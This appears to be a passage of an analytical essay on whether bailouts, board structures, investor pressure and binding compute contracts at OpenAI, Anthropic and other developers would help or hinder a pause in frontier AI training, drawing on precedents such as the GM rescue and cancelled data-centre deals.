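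Giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI would partly answer critics who say that the public carries the risks while shareholders keep the profits. It would also make the government an owner of a company it regulates, a conflict raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The stake would not let the government order a pause, but the government would lose money if a pause lowered the share price. If citizens received payments from the fund holding the stake, many more people would have a small interest in OpenAI's growth. Other AI companies may enter similar talks. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that Trump is interested in stakes in AI companies. The article opposes such stakes because they would concentrate more power in Washington.

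The administration still denies that it will need to rescue anyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI developers, though he meant responsibility for harm, not debts (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 21 October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Technology shares were falling around the world that week, and Meta's dropped sharply after it began spending more cash than it brought in.

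On 2 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that the industry could rescue itself. He acknowledged that some companies might have huge debts, but said richer companies already held their shares and loans and could buy or fund a company in trouble, according to Eastmoney's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (2026).

Such assurances are weak evidence of what officials would do in a crisis. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary in 2008, said on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy that he had never considered it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on the bank, but the government rescued AIG the next day.

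Some campaigners therefore want politicians to commit early to refusing a rescue. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urges Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. If lenders believed such a promise, they would lend more cautiously, and developers would probably take on fewer commitments that make a pause expensive. But lenders may not believe it, for the reason Paulson's example suggests.

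### Paying creditors is not the same as paying for training

A bailout need not keep the whole company going, including its development of new models, though people who worry about one often assume it would. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC kept deposits and payments running by moving the bank's business to a temporary bank, and customers could reach all their money by the following Monday. The government let the company itself end. Shareholders and some bondholders had no protection, the senior managers lost their jobs, and another bank bought most of the business within weeks.

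For an AI developer, the equivalent of a bank's deposits would be access to existing models, which hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on. Since most of Anthropic's computing budget goes on research, the company could be very profitable if it only served existing customers, for as long as they stayed. Its creditors might prefer that to an expensive attempt to catch up with a rival.

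The FDIC cannot take over an AI developer in this way, because its powers cover only banks and, since 2010, other financial companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. A developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy, as WorldCom did. With the court's permission, an American company in bankruptcy can reject contracts it has not finished performing. The supplier can then claim damages but usually recovers only part of them. In bankruptcy, Anthropic could in principle escape much of its take-or-pay bill, keep enough capacity for its customers and stop training.

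But this would push the losses onto the cloud companies, builders and lenders waiting to be paid. If the government rescued the developer to protect them, it would have to pay for the research computing as well. The developer would then have thousands of chips at no extra cost and a strong incentive to train on them. A rescue designed only to prevent a financial crisis could therefore unintentionally keep training going.

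The table shows how four forms of rescue would probably affect new training.

| Form of rescue | Whom it mainly protects | Likely effect on new training |
|---|---|---|
| The government pays the developer's computing contracts | Suppliers and their lenders | Continues, because the chips are already available |
| A richer company buys the developer | Customers and some lenders | Moves to the buyer |
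| A bankruptcy court keeps existing services running | Customers | Shrinks to what the business can afford |
| The government lends on conditions | The company and its workers | Depends on the conditions |

Hassett's idea of a rescue by other companies belongs in the second row. The most likely buyers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop models themselves and would want the failed company's researchers, chips and models for that work. They could also drop its safety framework.

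### What the carmakers had to accept

The rescue of General Motors (GM) and Chrysler is the best precedent for a government using a rescue to change what a company does. The Bush administration lent the two carmakers $17.4 billion in December 2008 and could demand the money back if they failed to produce credible plans for survival. President Obama rejected both plans in March 2009, forced out GM's chief executive, and gave GM 60 days to write a better plan. Both companies then went through bankruptcy with government money. The US government ended up owning about 61% of the new GM, which survived but dropped several brands, including Pontiac, Saturn and Hummer.

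Some rescue conditions also set targets for products. The Italian carmaker Fiat took over management of Chrysler with 20% of its shares, and could earn another 15% by meeting targets that included building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in America. A government could attach similar conditions to an AI rescue, for example by releasing money for new training only after outside testers had approved the developer's safeguards.

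The same rescue shows how conditions can weaken once the money has gone out. Obama said he had no interest in running GM, and the Treasury chose to stay out of its daily decisions. GM also planned to close more than a thousand dealerships. Dealers had businesses in almost every congressional district, and by the end of 2009 they had persuaded Congress to give them a right to arbitration. GM offered to take back more than 600 of them. A pause on AI training would not face a similar group of small businesses in every district, but the chip suppliers and landlords that would lose money from a long pause are large and well organised.

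### When a rescue would help or hinder a pause

Whether a rescued developer kept training would depend mostly on the government's reason for stepping in. An administration as intent on winning the AI race as Trump's would probably insist that training continue. Officials who mainly wanted to protect pension funds would have no reason to insist, but they might still pay for training by accident if they took over the developer's computing bills.

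A lender can require a borrower to stop certain work before the next payment, as the carmakers' lender did. A loan with strict terms would therefore give the public more control than the 5% stake that OpenAI has offered.

Congress could decide who writes those terms. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, so it could not easily lend to a single company as it did to AIG. The Treasury's 2008 rescue fund is closed to new spending. The Intel stake shows that an administration can find several billion dollars in existing programmes, but a rescue of a large AI developer would probably need a new law. From January 2027 Democrats will control both houses, and they could refuse to pass one that lacks a rule on pausing.

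Officials would have a much better chance of attaching a condition on training to a rescue if they had drafted the rule beforehand. The carmakers' rescue took about six months from the first loan to GM's bankruptcy, which gave the government time to reject two restructuring plans. When Lehman and AIG were collapsing, officials had only a few days. AI debts fall due more slowly than bank deposits, which should allow time to negotiate. But if several suppliers failed together, officials would be under pressure to pay first and discuss training later.

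## Who can order a pause, and whom they answer to

No government has yet had to rescue a frontier AI developer, so the people who can stop a training run still mostly work for the company running it. The coalition argument's third premise requires that those who would lose money from a pause have some power over these people. The best-known test of this is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board gave way to people with almost no legal control of the company, even though its own legal control was complete.

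### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's six directors owed their duty to its mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no votes. OpenAI had warned them in the subsidiary's operating agreement to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he returned and most of those directors left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

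Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered him and Greg Brockman a new research group to lead. Venture investors, including Thrive Capital, lobbied for Altman's return, and some considered suing the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake because Thrive had been about to buy shares from staff, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year.

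The staff's letter threatening to quit might have looked like a bluff without Microsoft's offer to hire them. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there, leaving the board in control of a company with almost no employees.

It is unclear how much of the revolt was about money. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never explained its decision in detail. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted Altman out, signed the staff letter.

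The crisis also did not test a pause, because the board dismissed its chief executive without telling anyone to stop training, and no rule required it to order a stop. A law firm that later reviewed the events found a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety or the pace of development. Staff would have much less reason to leave if a board kept its chief executive, named a specific danger and postponed one training run for two months. OpenAI's halt in 2026 caused no visible revolt, though its managers ordered that one themselves.

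The crisis shows that investors and employees can defeat a board in less than a week without any formal right to overrule it. But their strongest leverage was the staff's threat to leave, which depended on another company still building AI. If every developer had to pause, no rival could offer the staff a chance to keep training models.

### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

Investors later helped change OpenAI's structure as well. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could cut this to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Both attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October.

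OpenAI's subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can make the company halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

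On paper, no other large developer gives anyone more power to stop a model against management's wishes. The committee doesn't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the directors cannot lawfully object that stopping would cost investors too much. But the terms refer to releases, and it is less clear that the committee could halt a training run.

The Foundation is also less independent than it looks. Nearly all its directors sat on the company's board when the terms took effect, and the terms required only two of them, including the committee's chair, to be off that board within a year. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time. If a pause had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would have lost about $13 billion, roughly half of what it had just promised to spend on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

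The terms can change if the attorneys general agree. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before OpenAI's crisis. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of its board. Four of the five seats are now filled by the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation.

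The trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that selling new stock cannot dilute the share's voting power. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote the share, it follows the public shareholders' votes. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

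Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they wanted a pause and Dario Amodei did not, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports a limit on the trust's control of one of its four board seats. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without anyone's consent, one short of a majority. In a serious dispute, employees could decide who controls the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

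In October the trust did not have a working majority because one of its seats was empty and it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

If Amodei wanted a pause and investors did not, he could order one, as he did in November 2026, and public shareholders could not vote him out. Only the board could remove him, and the trust and the founders choose all of the board's members. Anthropic's structure therefore does far more to protect a pause the founders want than to help anyone force one on them.

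*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written before Anthropic published its prospectus, considers who could delay the company's next training run. The essay rejects four of five candidates. The exception is a board that answers to something other than the share price. Anthropic's board partly fits that description, but the trustees who choose most of its members are two steps removed from any training run.

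The structure can change in two main ways. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by the trust's lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

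Outsiders cannot settle this because the trust agreement is not public. loops found nothing in the company's charter that lets shareholders override the trust, and infers that any such power must be in the agreement. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, outside investors could not reach that threshold without them. That would protect the trust from those investors but make it depend on the founders, whom it is supposed to oversee.

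### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable outside body. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure for their lab, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

xAI was once a public benefit corporation too, but it gave up that status in 2024, before it became part of SpaceX. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026. A month earlier, three managers of public pension money, who together oversee more than $1 trillion, had objected to its planned governance. According to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026), they called it the most favourable to management that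 any company of that size had brought to American public markets.

| Developer | Who chooses the board | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | New terms with the two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Founders leaving, or a shareholder supermajority |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | They sell or give away enough shares |
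| Meta | Zuckerberg | He sells or gives away enough shares |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | He sells or gives away enough shares |

Ordinary investors cannot replace the board of any of the five companies against the wishes of those in control. If investors prevent pauses, they must do it another way.

### What directors may weigh, and who can sue

Shareholders might sue over a pause, but directors of an ordinary American company have wide freedom to accept a short-term loss, and judges rarely second-guess a board that has studied a decision and has no personal conflict of interest. A board could easily defend delaying a model to avoid a disaster and the lawsuits that would follow. It would have more trouble if it admitted that the delay would never benefit shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had tried to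 protect its community-minded policy from a minority shareholder, eBay. The judge would not accept a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for its shareholders.

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations removes most of that difficulty. Directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each of the three should get. Their decision stands if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

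Almost any pause with a documented safety reason would pass that test, but so would almost any refusal to pause. Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, so the people a dangerous model might harm cannot. In a listed company, shareholders need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $2 trillion, $2 million is a millionth of the shares, so a modest pension fund could sue Anthropic for being too cautious or not cautious enough, though it would probably lose either way.

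Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has been able to drop its benefit status by amending its charter, which takes board approval and a majority of the votes unless the charter requires more.

Shareholders have a better chance in court when a company has misled them. A developer that promised uninterrupted growth and then stopped training could face a securities lawsuit, whatever the law says about balancing shareholders' interests against other interests. Companies usually defend themselves by showing that they disclosed the risk, and Anthropic disclosed a great deal.

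### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic's S-1 contains about 94 pages of risk factors, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". EconoTimes reported that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, before the listing, that it had delayed pretraining a new model to protect it against theft. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors, and told buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Someone who bought the shares after reading this would have little basis for claiming that a safety delay surprised them.

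Anthropic also gave investors reasons to expect it to keep going. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities might therefore advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal business. Rijo reported that the first amendment to the filing, on 2 November, added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

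In mid-October one investor, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the IPO, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026).

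Levine's reasons were partly financial. He warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could sharply lower the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). The funds he oversees hold $330 billion for more than 750,000 people. An investor that owns a little of almost everything has good reason to care about such a failure at any one AI company, because it would also damage the investor's other holdings.

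This is weak evidence against the idea that investors always push for speed. The city had less than $10 million in Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, or about 0.003% of the funds' money, so asking for a delay cost it almost nothing. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Levine repeated his warning on 2 November and criticised the weak rights of ordinary shareholders. His two demands could conflict, since shareholders with more votes might use those votes to oppose a pause. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November.

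### Pressure without votes

Investors without votes can still refuse to invest more. Amazon and Google can hold back part of their promised investment in Anthropic if the company misses growth targets, and SoftBank used a similar condition to push OpenAI into restructuring. This pressure is strongest on a company that will soon need cash. Anthropic has just raised enough to pay its bills for a year or more without growing, so it can disappoint investors for a while. Even so, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says its managers are likely to spend their first years on the stock market asking for patience. OpenAI still forecasts a large cash shortfall, and its Foundation cannot make anyone lend the company money.

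Some investors and lenders also have consent rights, meaning a company needs their agreement before taking certain steps. Under an earlier Anthropic charter, some matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors (five out of seven) or the one director whom preferred shareholders elected. According to loops, a secret agreement listed those matters. Outsiders don't know whether slowing down was among them. Investors usually give up consent rights when a company goes public.

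Mills reports that if Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could also default on other agreements, which might force it to repay debts early and lose access to computing. A pause doesn't trigger any of this while Anthropic keeps paying its bills. But if a long pause reduced revenue so much that the company missed a payment, several creditors could demand their money at once.

Staff may have the most effective informal power. Anthropic's employees can leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, and their vote could settle a dispute over the trust's fourth seat. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Most of their stake therefore still rises and falls with the share price.

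Yet employees who own shares might vote for caution. Anthropic said in its S-1 that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization", and many employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Employees who accepted lower pay to work on safety, or who fear the technology, could threaten to resign if their company refused to pause. A pause would cost them money, but their shares also make them rich enough to leave.

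### Does founder control protect a pause?

Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholder pressure, as Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The argument is that founders who worry about AI can then accept a fall in the share price that would get another chief executive fired. The training delay that Amodei announced less than two weeks after the listing fits this argument. Investors also seem willing to accept weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

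The usual reply is that founders own the same shares as everyone else. Each of Anthropic's co-founders holds about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At a $2 trillion valuation, that stake is worth about $28 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them $2.8 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces the personal loss to under $600 million. But a founder who cares about the causes that will receive the money still has a reason to want the shares to be worth more.

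I doubt personal wealth is the main problem. Someone with $28 billion can lose a tenth of it without noticing much difference. Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but OpenAI signed some of the industry's largest computing contracts under him. Ambition, fear of losing to rivals and a belief that their own company is the safest can push founders to continue whether or not they own shares.

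Founder control leaves a few people free to pause, and whether they do depends on who they are. Zuckerberg and Musk are at least as free to do so as Amodei. At Anthropic, founder control also depends on the founders staying. If their special share lapsed, public shareholders would presumably elect the three directors the founders now choose, and the majority chosen by the trust would be the only directors not tied to the share price. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of its four trustees made their name in AI.

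## AI infrastructure commitments that were dropped, cut or enforced

Even a founder who fully controls a developer can stop paying for computing only as far as its contracts allow. Many of those contracts are secret, and companies in trouble often renegotiate them, so some of the best evidence of how binding they are comes from companies that tried to get out of them. Of the several that tried in 2025 and 2026, some seem to have left at no cost, and one lost billions of dollars.

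### Promises that nobody had signed

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025. OpenAI promised only to explore renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips there in early 2026. It later put the plan on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. According to Дорошенко, in *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*, the project had neither confirmed funding nor a grid connection, and OpenAI had not visited the site. The $26 billion of declared investment was a theoretical value for the equipment. OpenAI and Nvidia therefore probably owed nobody anything when they stopped.

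Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI involved far more money, up to $100 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia told its shareholders it had no assurance of reaching a final agreement. It invested $30 billion the following February, and OpenAI had no contract under which it could demand the rest. OpenAI still raised a very large sum from the other investors in that round.

Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus was also cut before Nvidia had signed anything, from a proposed $250 billion to $105 billion. The signed guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, as Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, and Nvidia invested $1.5 billion in the site's developer, SB Energy. If the original proposal was for all 8 gigawatts, about four fifths of the cut came from covering less of the campus and the rest from guaranteeing less per gigawatt.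 OpenAI has signed leases for the whole campus, so roughly 3.75 gigawatts have a tenant but no guarantee. Lenders may be as wary of relying on OpenAI alone for that capacity as they were for the first phase.

The data centre builder Crusoe announced a campus in Wyoming with the energy company Tallgrass in July 2025 and hoped to expand it to 10 gigawatts. Crusoe had local permits but no customer, and in June 2026 it said it had paused the plan. 杨's *报道：Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止* relays a different account from Bloomberg's sources, who said that Google, the likely customer, had doubts about the cost and schedule under Crusoe, and that Crusoe was under pressure to leave. Crusoe had held exclusive talks with a potential customer but had not signed a formal agreement. Oracle had considered the project before Google and doubted its power supply.

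The local utility, Black Hills, said the project was not paused and the data centre should open in early 2028. Shares in Bloom Energy, which has supply links to the project, rose more than 6% that Thursday, perhaps because its investors cared more about whether the campus would be built than about who would build it. On 6 November Crusoe announced that Google had acquired the site. Crusoe lost its role as developer, though it was presumably paid for the land and permits. When a company announces a "pause" in AI construction, it may only have lost its customer.

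### Microsoft's withdrawals in 2025

Microsoft gave up much more capacity in early 2025. The investment bank TD Cowen reported in February that it had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, and in March that it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Much of this was in preliminary agreements that Microsoft chose not to turn into leases. According to TD Cowen, Microsoft used delays in delivering buildings and power as grounds for ending leases it had signed.

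Analysts thought Microsoft had more data center space than it expected to need, partly because it had decided not to support some of OpenAI's future training. Google and Meta took over some of the space. Landlords who found a new tenant quickly may have lost little.

Microsoft may have regretted the decision. In October 2025 it said it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026. A developer that gave up capacity to pause a project could face the same shortage when it wanted to resume, even if its contract let it cancel for free.

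### Power, neighbours and courts

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had also left a data centre deal with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). A year earlier it had committed to using computing power at a site Nscale plans to build in Loughton, on the north-eastern edge of London. Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, had presented it as Britain's largest "sovereign" AI data centre. Williams (2026) reported in *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project* that the grid operator could not connect the site before the next decade. Microsoft said its decision applied only to this site and that it remained Nscale's partner.

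Nscale still intends to build the £2 billion project without Microsoft, its best-known customer, and is looking for other sources of energy (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) connects the loss of Microsoft to Nscale's hopes of listing its shares.

Lawsuits ended a plan by QTS, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone, to build the world's largest data centre campus. QTS had initial approval to build on 2,100 acres in Virginia, but opponents sued for years, and a defective newspaper notice proved decisive. QTS had abandoned the plan by early July 2026 (Uko, 2026, *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus*), even though Blackstone is one of the largest investors in data centres.

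Amazon dropped four planned data centres in northern Virginia because of local opposition. Homes and other buildings will go on the site instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. An owner can leave such a site fairly cheaply before construction because the land still has value to other buyers.

Another company, Prometheus, cancelled a data center proposal near Casper, Wyoming, in October but kept its project in Uinta County, which had already cleared several county approvals (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Prometheus cancels data center proposal near Casper*). Prometheus may have had other reasons, but a company with two sites will usually keep the one where it has made more progress.

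### What SoftBank paid to leave

Leaving a project becomes expensive once a company has signed contracts and started paying. By early 2026 SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of power generation, more than the state of Connecticut has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. It later cancelled reservations for the gas turbines and lost $3.7 billion.

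SoftBank disclosed the price on 10 November. It recorded a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion), which breaks down as follows in EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment*:

- ¥457.0 billion ($2.85 billion) was for advances that the suppliers did not have to refund.
- ¥140.2 billion ($880 million) was for contract changes and settlements.

The loss equals about 39% of the roughly $9.48 billion SoftBank had paid towards the equipment by the end of September, and more than three quarters of its net loss for the half-year. Elon Musk had claimed that SoftBank was defaulting on the turbines, which SoftBank denied. The settlements suggest that SoftBank negotiated an exit with at least some suppliers.

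SoftBank's financial report attributed the loss to changing requirements across its American projects, and the company had bought the equipment partly for the campus in Ohio. But Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, reports that SoftBank first attributed the loss to data centre projects in Ohio and then called it "completely unrelated" to them. It is therefore hard to tell whether SoftBank needed fewer turbines, different ones, or the same ones later.

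This case complicates the idea that a developer pausing alone could recover most of its costs while computing is scarce. Gas turbines were scarce too, and their manufacturers kept SoftBank's advance payments even though they could presumably sell its places in the queue to other buyers. Scarcity helps the party that has the right to resell, which in SoftBank's case was probably the supplier.

SoftBank may also qualify for up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years, but only on future equipment purchases. Earning all of them would reduce its loss to about $1.6 billion. The rebates give SoftBank a reason to start buying again after cutting its orders. An AI developer that left a compute contract on similar terms would have to resume buying chips or cloud services to earn the rebates.

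### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a large data centre campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. A unit of the investment firm Blue Owl is developing it, and Oracle is the main tenant. State officials repeatedly refused a route for its gas pipeline. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle gave the developer notice of force majeure in September 2026, citing possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause suspends or excuses a party's duties when an event outside its control prevents it from performing them.

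The force majeure notice does not free Oracle from the lease. A source told Reuters that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances, has to pay the debt costs and is responsible for securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). If the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, force majeure only lets Oracle pay the lower development-stage rent for longer. The higher rent would then start later but last as long as originally agreed.

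By a rough estimate from the source's figures, Oracle would pay most of the cost of a delay. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9% a year ($270 million) during development and expects about 11% ($330 million) after completion. If the project were delayed by a year, Blue Owl would receive $60 million less in the year the campus should have opened, but it would get the missing year of full rent at the end of the lease. Oracle would pay for an extra year without a working data centre. That would cost it about $270 million for Blue Owl's return plus a year of debt costs, which are probably much larger because projects like this usually borrow most of their money.

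Most of these terms come from one unnamed person. Blue Owl said the notice does not change the financial commitments to the project, which is consistent with those terms. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, but its shares fell about 4% that day. OpenAI might share some of the cost of a delay, depending on the undisclosed terms of its contract with Oracle.

Power was also the problem at Loughton, but Microsoft was able to leave. The difference was probably who had promised to provide the power. Oracle had taken on that job in New Mexico. At Loughton, Microsoft was waiting for computing that Nscale could not deliver on time, and could reasonably argue that Nscale was at fault.

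A developer that stopped training for safety reasons would be in a position more like Oracle's, because its suppliers would have delivered what they promised and it would no longer want the capacity. Microsoft's exits are therefore a poor guide to what a safety pause would cost, unless a landlord was late in delivering capacity.

### Outcomes by type of commitment

The table arranges the main cases from the loosest commitment to the firmest.

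| Commitment | Case | Outcome | Who bore the loss | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Stargate UK | On hold | No disclosed loss | Energy costs and regulation |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion became $30 billion | OpenAI, though others also invested | The parties never finalised it |
| Proposed guarantee | Nvidia and the Ohio campus | Up to $250 billion became $105 billion | SB Energy and its lenders have less cover | Smaller first phase |
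| Permits, but no signed customer | Crusoe in Wyoming | Google bought the site | Crusoe lost its role | Google's doubts about cost and schedule |
| Initial approval | QTS in Virginia | Abandoned | QTS | Lawsuits |
| Preliminary agreements and some leases | Microsoft in 2025 | Dropped | Landlords, until they found new tenants | Lower expected demand and late delivery |
| Customer agreement | Microsoft at Loughton | Microsoft left | Nscale | No grid connection until the 2030s |
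| Signed equipment contracts | SoftBank's turbines | Cancelled or changed | SoftBank, $3.73 billion | Changing requirements |
| Lease without an exit | Project Jupiter | Still in force | Mostly Oracle, if there is a delay | Power delays |

Commitments were much more expensive to drop once they were signed. Nvidia withdrew up to $215 billion of unsigned promises to OpenAI and SB Energy, apparently without paying a penalty, while SoftBank lost $3.73 billion on contracts it had signed. But some signed commitments were not hard to leave. Microsoft ended some of its leases when its landlords were late, whereas Oracle reportedly cannot end its lease.

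None of the cases involves an unpaid loan, mainly because no large borrower in these deals has yet run out of money. Oracle and SoftBank could both still pay their bills, and SoftBank sold more than $11 billion of high-risk bonds in September, according to Wilkins.

These cases cannot be used to estimate a cancellation rate. Reporters cover failed deals but seldom cover contracts that both sides fulfil, so the table probably makes commitments look less binding than they are. It may also omit commitments that companies renegotiated in private. The loss figures are incomplete because only SoftBank published one.

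Several projects continued after one of their members left. Google replaced Crusoe in Wyoming, and Google and Meta took space that Microsoft had given up. Nscale wants to continue at Loughton. A developer pausing alone could therefore probably transfer some of its capacity to another company, but the industry might not slow down, since that company would be using the chips.

Anthropic's contract with Nscale may be the next test. If Nscale missed a deadline at a site meant for Anthropic, and the contract allowed Anthropic to leave, its decision would show how much it valued the capacity. But the supplier would be at fault, as it was for Microsoft at Loughton, so even an easy exit would not show that Anthropic could leave over a safety concern.

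### Safety was not the reason in any of these cases

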